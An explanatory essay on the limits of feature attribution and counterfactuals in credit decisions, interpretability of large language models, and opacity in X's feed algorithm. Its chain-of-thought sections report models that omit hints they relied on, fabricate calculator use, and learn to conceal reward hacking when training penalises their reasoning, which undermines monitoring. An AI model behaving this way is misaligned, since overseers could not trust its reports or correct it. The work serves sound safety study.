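A feature can have a positive score even if raising it would not raise the output, and a score of zero even if it made a difference, though people often assume otherwise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to two properties shared by Shapley values and another method, Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

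Completeness can prevent a score from showing how a small change in an input would affect the result. If risk depended on income alone, for example, completeness would require income's score to equal the applicant's risk minus the average risk. That score would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered her risk.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, and every class of models flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as "risk rises with income" and "risk falls with income". Then

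guaranteed true-positive rate + guaranteed true-negative rate ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but give her the same score, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

A similar construction shows how a score of zero can conceal discrimination. Suppose another lender's model gives these risks:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
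|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 12% | 2% |
| Late payment | 14% | 24% |

A loan applicant who was born abroad and has a late payment might be compared with a baseline applicant who was born in the country and has none. Changing the baseline's birthplace before adding the late payment lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, while changing it afterwards raises the risk by 10. These effects average to zero, so birthplace has a Shapley value of zero and the late payment is assigned the whole 12-point difference between the two applicants. Yet with a cut-off of 15%, the same applicant born in the country would have had a risk of 14% and received the loan.

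These are worst cases that real training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and checked the scores against what happened when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, at least for neural networks.

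Günther and colleagues reach a related result by studying what a reader can learn from an explanation about how the model treats other people. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least some pattern of predictions for a sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, but Shapley values don't meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Whatever scores an applicant receives, the tree could still make any combination of decisions about any finite group of other applicants. The scores become informative once the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. Counterfactuals that are merely close to the applicant follow the same pattern. However, a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative even for a complex model, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as her. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by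 also publishing how complex its model is or how sharply its output can change.

### When Shapley values can be computed efficiently

The formula for a feature's SHAP score has a term for every set of the other features. With twenty features, each score has 524,288 terms, and each term compares two averages over the baseline population. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the form of the model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the features are independent, computing the scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor.

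That average is easy to compute for a decision tree: multiply the value at each end point by the share of people who reach it, then add the results. A forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so the same method works for forests. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* reports exact Shapley values for tree-based models that warn of complications during surgery.

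Exact feature scores are, surprisingly, intractable to compute for logistic regression. The model passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and nobody knows a fast, exact way to average the curve over all combinations of features. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead, where each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This generally doesn't work for neural networks. Van den Broeck and colleagues find that exact computation can be intractable even for trivial models if the features depend on one another and the method accounts for this.

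Programs for networks therefore estimate the scores from a random sample of feature sets. More computing time makes the estimates more precise, but the objections of Bilodeau and colleagues apply even to exact scores.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Many writers have hoped that people could spot a bad decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea with a decision tree of unlimited depth, trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The tree rejected an application to borrow 1,344. In the nearest counterfactual, the applicant asked for 1,382 and was approved. According to LIME, too, asking for more improved this person's chances.

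Something is clearly wrong with this model, which classified 68% of the test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. But the oddity does not show that the refusal was a mistake, since perhaps the bank should have refused the larger loan as well.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and a rule-based method called Anchors can establish, at best, that a model errs somewhere near the applicant whose decision is being explained. In an example like one of theirs, a bank lends to people whose chance of repaying is above 50%. The model puts one applicant's chance at 40% and a very similar applicant's at 52%, so the bank refuses the first and approves the second. Anyone who believes that similar people deserve the same decision will rightly suspect an error. But the true chances are 20% and 26%, both below the threshold, so the error is the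 approval. Most models err somewhere near the applicant, so showing that this one does gives the bank little reason to reverse a particular decision.

They propose three better kinds of evidence. One is an error in the applicant's record, such as a late payment by someone else with the same name. Another is relevant information that the model never used, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third is disagreement among models that the bank had equal reason to choose. If 30% of these models approve her and 70% refuse her, at least 30% are wrong about her, whichever decision her data warrant. If the bank picked one of them at random, its decision had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, though it does not show that the refusal was a mistake.

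*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) comes to much the same conclusion about errors in the record. A counterfactual reveals a wrong entry only if it happens to mention that entry, so it is simpler for the bank to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct. Counterfactuals become useful once she has shown that the late payment was not hers. The bank can then rerun the model without it, get 10%, and see that the mistake changed the decision.

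*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This criticism is fair for LIME, whose surrogate model gave the wrong result for the applicant with one problem in the example above. It is less fair for exact Shapley values, which summarise the model's real outputs, though in a form that is easy to misread. It does not apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) warns that, in credit scoring, technical explanations will formally satisfy transparency rules but tell consumers little they can use.

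### Which uses survive

Developers can still use these explanations for debugging, because they can check whatever an explanation suggests. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. If LIME gives a large weight to something odd, such as the typeface of a scanned form, the developer can change the typeface and see whether the output changes. Checking a false lead takes some time, but these checks may reveal a fault that the accuracy figures didn't show.

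A developer should be cautious about using these explanations to draw conclusions about borrowers. Suppose that credit card debt predicts default and student debt does not, but the bank records only total debt and student debt. A good model will subtract student debt from the total. Student debt then gets a score that suggests it protects against default, although it is unrelated to default. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals all give weight to such variables. Scores can also change when a developer retrains the model. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read heart traces and differed only in the random numbers used in training. All the networks performed well, but their explanations had an average correlation of just 0.52.

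Recourse means telling people how to get a better decision next time. Vaassen (2022) gives a reason to provide it in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, arguing that people who do not know what affects a life-changing decision cannot plan their lives around it, even if the decision is accurate and fair. Counterfactuals can meet this need. The objection that they reveal little about how the model treats other people does not apply here, because our applicant wants to know how it would treat her if she had less debt, and the bank can run the model on exactly that case. Feature scores are much less suitable, since they do not reliably show which way to move a feature or whether moving it would be enough.

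Even a correct counterfactual may be poor advice. It may require something impossible, such as becoming three years younger. Huang and Grote also note that changing one feature often changes others. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt with her savings will have less in savings, which the model may also count. A complex model that would approve her with debts at 38% of her income might still reject her at 36%. The bank should therefore test a range of realistic changes, and its advice holds only as long as the bank keeps the same model.

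These explanations can still show that a model relies on a forbidden feature, but not that it doesn't. If changing only the applicant's birthplace turns a refusal into an approval, then the refusal depended on birthplace. Huang and Grote argue that this entitles the applicant to a review, even if some other change would have been smaller or more important. Freiesleben and colleagues do not dispute this, since they deliberately set discrimination aside. A Shapley value can also provide evidence of reliance. The formula above gives exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores, so a nonzero value, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature.

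Failing to find such a change proves much less. A model may refuse a non-white woman even if either her race is changed to white or her sex to male, but approve her if both are changed. Changing only a person's birthplace will also fail to detect a model that relies on postcodes in a segregated city.

A bank that chooses which counterfactual to send an applicant can truthfully say that less debt would have changed the decision, and omit that a different birthplace would have changed it too. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants test their own what-if questions on the model, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

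## What can be learned about how a large language model reaches an answer

Suppose the bank gives a large language model the applicant's whole file, including a letter explaining her late payment, and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The model writes a paragraph that recommends refusal and lists her debts and the late payment as the reasons. It produced those reasons as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words, and it could have written the same paragraph if her birthplace had decided the outcome. To find out whether the stated reasons determined the recommendation, someone has to examine the calculations inside the model or have good grounds for trusting what it writes.

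### Why language models are the hardest case

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph of reasons takes a hundred or more of these runs. No single calculation in the model corresponds to the decision to refuse the applicant, unlike in the scorecard, where one sum determined it.

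Language models have billions of parameters and sometimes trillions. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take more than 30 years.

A language model also has too many possible inputs to test them all. The loan model in the previous section only had to handle four kinds of applicant, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different letters of just 100 tokens. A tester can still change the birthplace and run the model again, but nobody can list all the changes worth trying. For example, the model may have denied the loan because of one apologetic phrase that no tester would think to remove.

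Many of the network's neurons (the individual units in a layer) seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three events in applicants' letters. Illness raises the first neuron to 1, divorce raises the second to 1, and job loss raises both to 0.7. If both neurons are at 0.7, the letter may describe a job loss, or a milder illness together with a milder divorce.

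### Separating the concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on the activations of the language model, meaning the numbers that its neurons output as it processes text. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of components, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call these components features, though they are patterns the autoencoder has learned and not inputs such as income or debt. In outline, the calculation is

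a = JumpReLU(W × x)

ŷ = D × a

and training adjusts the matrices W and D to minimise

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × total activity of the features

Here x is the set of activations, a is the list of features, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. In a sparse autoencoder, the target y is x itself, so the features must contain enough information to rebuild the activations they came from. The second term penalises using many features at once.

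In the example of the letters, the autoencoder can rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from job loss at strength 1, or from illness and divorce at 0.7 each. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty leads the autoencoder to use job loss. This is a good guess if few letters mention both illness and divorce, but it is wrong for the applicant whose letter mentions both. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

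An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how that state leads to the next. To describe that step, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder. It has the same form as an autoencoder, except that x is the input to a layer's neurons and y is their output, so the features stand in for the layer's calculation. In the paper's version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer. Replacing all the neurons with these features produces a "replacement model", which researchers can study in place of the original.

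### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their replacement model had 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed correctly with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers traced the answer as follows:

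1. They ran the prompt through the original model and recorded its activations.
2. They replaced the neurons with features, of which about a hundred are active at each token. The features never reproduce the activations exactly, so the researchers added a correction for the difference, called an error node.
3. They held the model's attention fixed. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simply the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight.
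4. They drew these effects as a graph and removed the parts that contributed little to the answer. The standard settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They grouped features with related meanings by hand and gave each group a label.
6. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped each group, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

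The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, and "capital" features activating features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both led to "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route operated alongside a shortcut.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, and it shows that the Texas step helped cause the answer.

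### What the trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Even without its minor parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The short chain from Dallas to Austin is a person's summary of such a graph, which is itself a summary of the model's computation.

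The replacement model is also only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so the figure applies to moderately difficult cases. The error nodes make the replacement match the original on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret them.

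The graphs leave out some parts of the calculation altogether. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In the bank's case, it might show that the late payment affected the recommendation, but not why the model drew on that sentence rather than the one about the applicant's new job. The graphs also have trouble explaining why something did not happen. If the applicant asks why her letter did not help her, the answer involves features that stayed inactive, and these do not appear in the graph.

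Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, and Anthropic has released tools for tracing models whose parameters are public. Tracing requires access to a model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model can't do the tracing itself.

### Training a language model to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the weights set to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform a simple programming task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These parts were often small enough to follow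 from beginning to end, and their neurons tended to represent recognisable things, such as whether the text was inside a quotation.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made it more readable but less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They also estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Readability therefore still requires a large sacrifice in language models, whereas Rudin could argue that it requires almost none for tables of loan records.

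### Newer ways of looking inside

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that describes a model's activations in sentences instead of lists of features (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic, training scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original, and the descriptions become more informative as the score improves.

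Decoding a model's internal activity into text saves researchers from interpreting thousands of features by hand and lets them notice things they were not looking for. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the decoded text referred to an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding set. This matters to anyone who relies on test results, since a model that recognizes a test might behave differently outside one.

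*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out, however, that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. Training rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation, and a false statement can help it do so. The paper recommends treating a repeated theme as a lead until other evidence supports it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with their own findings, presenting them as case studies and checking them by independent methods.

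### Will inspection become reliable?

The most optimistic researchers think neural networks are easier to understand than the field has assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer made sense to researchers. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also maintains that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, researchers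 can study the network itself, without first training an imperfect copy.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models respond to few inputs, are easy to describe briefly and are predictable. One example is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally also responds to tornadoes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the work has divided researchers and that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

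Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, people may still be unable to understand a language model's answers. A random forest can be hard to understand even when each of its trees is readable, and a language model would have the same problem on a far larger scale. Cammarata would presumably reply that AI agents can run the necessary experiments in bulk, as the essay recommends. That may well make the work feasible, but someone still has to decide which of the thousands of small contributions to an answer belong in an explanation that a loan officer can use.

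Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but its aims have become more modest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), published on December 3, describes a substantial shift over the past year towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and tracing its causes. Lindsey attributes the shift to the urgency of these problems, not to a failure of the earlier programme. But the 2025 papers already predicted that better methods would replace their own and warned that their method would very likely miss important calculations in a safety audit.

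The optimists may turn out to be right about parts of a model before anyone can fully explain the whole. So far, the successes justify using inspection to test a specific suspicion, such as whether birthplace affected a recommendation, but not relying on it to find every cause of an answer.

### Reading the working instead

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This text is much easier to read than a graph of features, and there is good reason to expect it to be informative. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps in sequence in one run. If the model writes down an intermediate result, later runs can use it, much as people write down partial results in long multiplication. When a task needs more steps than fit into one run, some of the calculation has to pass through the text.

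In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. They warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and should supplement other safety methods. They also warn that developers could easily lose the opportunity to use it through the way they build and train models.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer when the task is easy. A model can weigh a late payment against a new job in a single run without writing anything down, so its written reasons may play no part in the result. In training, developers often reward a correct final answer whether or not the working led to it. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a model makes some choices before it writes the words that seem to lead up to them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features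 for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the second line began and influenced the words that came before "rabbit". They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. A model could likewise settle on recommending that a loan be refused before it writes its first reason.

The same researchers used circuit tracing to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working with its internal calculation in three arithmetic problems. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it calculated the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

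In the third problem, the prompt included an answer of 4 that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model needed to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as a step towards the answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new answer. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model got the right result whatever the user suggested.

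### Measuring how often the working omits a cause

That problem contained a planted hint, and researchers can use such hints to test written reasoning on a large scale without looking inside the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it.

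When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as something the model had obtained through unauthorised access, which an overseer would particularly want to know. Claude acknowledged relying on this hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on questions where a planted flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

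These results show that written reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but the rates do not apply to every task. A model can use a hint in one run without needing to write about it. Long tasks require written intermediate steps, so the text should show more of how the model reached its answer. A loan recommendation is closer to the hint test, because the birthplace on the form is also a simple cue that a model could use without mentioning it. Reasons that omit birthplace are therefore poor evidence that it played no part.

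Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are old models, and recent evidence suggests the problem is growing in some of the most capable ones. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable network can fit more steps into a single run, so it needs to write out less of the calculation.

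A model's design can further reduce how much of its reasoning appears in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. Marcus (2026) objected in *Red Alert* that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. A developer might defend the technique on the grounds that text carries information slowly, but the methods described above are not yet dependable enough for internal monitoring to replace monitoring of the text.

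What can be learned also depends on how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability. A model with such control could more easily leave a cause of its answer out of its reasoning, though the score does not show that it does. Cheng notes that nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

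### What happens when training penalises the working

Written reasoning can also lose its value by accident. Developers often penalise a model in training for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. A program might, for instance, recognise the test cases and return the expected answers without computing anything. When Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, it described a training run in which this penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

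A model that is penalized when it writes about taking shortcuts can avoid the penalty by giving them up or by no longer mentioning them. If it only stops mentioning them, it keeps the high score they earn. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the model can learn to conceal its shortcuts without anyone intending it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

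The table converts these percentages into counts. The conversion assumes 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise in the signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts, and about four times as many went unmentioned. But counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a fall of about 10%, and searching for telltale words would have shown a fall of 61%.

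In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalising the reasoning, rather than training alone, caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and the percentages are unlikely to be the same elsewhere. Even with the penalty on it, the reasoning still mentioned most of the hacks at the end, so it remained of some use. Google cites the result as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

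Like Google, Anthropic made this mistake, and did so more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Afterward, if a model's written reasoning shows few signs of misconduct, observers can't tell whether the model behaves well or has learned not to mention its misconduct. If a developer then uses that reasoning to start training the next model, that model may also learn not to mention misconduct. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its own risk assessment. This reduces the harm to the assessment, but it doesn't protect outsiders who read the reasoning.

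An explanation is better evidence when nobody has trained the model to make it look good. If a bank penalised its model whenever the reasons for a refusal mentioned birthplace, the mentions would soon disappear from the letters the regulator sees, but the recommendations might be unchanged. The bank should instead penalise differences in the recommendations, which it can measure by changing only the birthplace.

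Internal inspection is vulnerable in the same way. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if developers reward a model for activations that a natural language autoencoder describes as harmless, the model could learn to produce such activations without changing its behaviour. Developers can still act on either kind of evidence, for instance to correct faulty training data, but they need to keep some of it out of training as an independent check.

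### One answer and the model as a whole

The most dependable evidence about how a model reached one answer still comes from rerunning it with a changed input. Because the model picks tokens partly at random, a single rerun proves little. If it recommends refusal in 120 of 200 runs with a foreign birthplace and in 80 of 200 with a domestic one, the birthplace affects the recommendation, whatever written reasons the model gives. Those reasons can help the bank choose what to change. If the reasons focus on a gap in the applicant's employment, the bank can fill in the gap and see how often the recommendation improves.

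In some cases, a developer with access to the parameters can go further by suppressing the features for birthplace and checking whether the recommendation changes, as the researchers did with Texas. This could show how birthplace affected the recommendation, for example through an association with risk or with a particular language. But no current method can give the applicant a list of the factors that led to her refusal that is guaranteed to include every important one.

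For the model as a whole, inspection is much better at establishing that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains a hidden mechanism that penalises foreign applicants. An inspection would detect such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

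Lindsey and colleagues reach the same judgement without the arithmetic. They think a clean result from their method should only very modestly lower our estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous. With a detection rate of 95%, however, the same result would reduce that chance to about 0.6%, but nobody has shown that any method detects hidden mechanisms in large models that reliably.

The regulator can learn more about discrimination from the model's outputs. The bank could run 10,000 past applications through the model, once with each birthplace, and compare the refusal rates. This test measures the average effect of the stated birthplace on similar applicants without explaining the mechanism. The test does not measure effects that work through postcodes or the wording of a letter, and its result may not hold for applicants who write very different letters.

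## How the system around the model adds to opacity

Suppose the bank goes back to the clerk's scorecard, under which it refuses only applicants who have both a recent late payment and debts above 40% of their income. An applicant earns 30,000 a year, owes 11,000 (37% of her income) and has one recent late payment, so she should score 70 and get the loan. But instead of asking applicants what they owe, the bank now uses software it bought to estimate their debts from bank statements. The software wrongly counts her monthly transfers to her sister as repayments of another loan and estimates her debts at 13,000, or 43% of her income. She scores 40, and the bank refuses her.

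The card is as readable as before, and "debts above 40% of income" is the correct reason under its rules. The mistake happened in a part of the system that neither she nor the clerk can see.

Another bank might instead use a neural network that nobody can read, but keep a record of the inputs, the output, the version of the network and the cut-off for every application. When the applicant complains, this bank can find the figure of 13,000, trace it to the software, rerun the network with 11,000 and correct the mistake without explaining how the network works.

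### Modules that change each other's results

The European Parliamentary Research Service lists technical properties that make algorithmic systems opaque: the scale of the data, division into modules, iterative processing, random tie-breaking, connections between decisions, and processes learned from data. Most of these can affect a system even when its model is simple.

Engineers divide software into modules so that each team can work without knowing how the other teams' modules work. This makes large systems possible, but a change in one module can then alter the results of another that nobody has touched. If the statement-reading software starts to count overdrafts as debt, the bank will refuse more people even though the card hasn't changed, and someone who examines only the card won't find out why.

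### What Twitter published in 2023

Social media feeds are much larger systems of this kind, and one company has published a good deal of its code. Twitter released much of its recommendation system on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. The system collects posts that a user might want to see, predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise react to each one, and ranks them by

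score = Σ weight × P(action)

Trained models supply the probabilities, and the company chooses the weights.

Twitter published code for running the system and training its models, but not the trained models or the data, so outsiders could not run the models to find out why a tweet had reached a particular person. Releasing the models and data would have violated users' privacy, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that publishing the algorithm without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors". Twitter also withheld the code that trained its detectors for most kinds of rule-breaking, because it feared people would game them. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that key parameters and sets of features were missing too.

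That was too harsh, because outsiders did learn some important things. Narayanan considered the weights the most important disclosure. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the author engaged with it. Twitter changed the weights often, so it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately.

The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who did not. Narayanan warned against inferring that subscribers' readership grew by the same factors. A higher score brings more readers, whose reactions affect later predictions, so the final effect on readership could be less than twofold or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure it.

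### Where the trail ends

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of this code that X published in September 2025. It has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so they started from the finished feed and traced each part of it back to whatever produced it. They sorted the parts into four classes:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
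| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The ranking pipeline drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow (0.75 in the code, but X can override it) |
| Interface only | That the system calls something, and what comes back | Labels such as "spam" from X's language model, Grok |
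| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

An analysis of X's published code found 13 places where code that runs depends on something X did not publish. The missing pieces include the ranking models and the production values of 30 ranking weights, which are all set to zero in the published code. Most of the parts that decide which posts appear, and in what order, cannot be read, and the parts that can be read are mostly minor.

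Publishing more code can also mislead. X had left old parts of the system in the repository, including the switch for a rule that once gave verified authors easier access to non-followers' feeds. A reader who did not check whether this code was still in use might have reported the rule as current. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to missing parameters in the abandoned code, each of which looked like a reference to a missing part of the live system.

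### From written rules to a learned model

The effect of a subscription on ranking became harder to see when a model replaced a written rule. In 2023 anyone could read that the system multiplied a subscriber's score by 2 or 4. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or no longer ran, and the ranking model took a post author's verification status, which people can buy, as an input. That status might raise a post's score a lot, a little or not at all, and readers cannot tell which from the code.

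Moderation changed similarly. The 2023 system used classifiers whose design was visible even though their parameters were not. The 2025 code can instead take labels from Grok, but it receives only the labels and contains no definition of "slop" or "low quality".

X went further with a rewritten system in January 2026. In the May version of its description of the system, X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on Grok now reads what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each post. The 2023 system also used learned predictions, so the change was smaller than Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, suggested when he told Engadget that the older version calculated scores from the real numbers of likes and shares (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,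 researchers say*, 2026). The rewrite removed the inputs and adjustments that people had designed and named, and with them most of what an outsider could learn by reading the code.

The January release also left out the trained model and, "for security reasons", the weights. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that an earlier Grok model was public but the final one used in X was not. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases give the false impression that outsiders can use them for oversight.

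X answered part of this criticism later in the year. In May it added a small demonstration model that anyone could run. In August it published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, with the weights, and its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said people could run the ranker outside the company, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows users whether labels on their account or posts might limit their reach. Social Media Today reports that the test covers a random group of accounts at least a year old.

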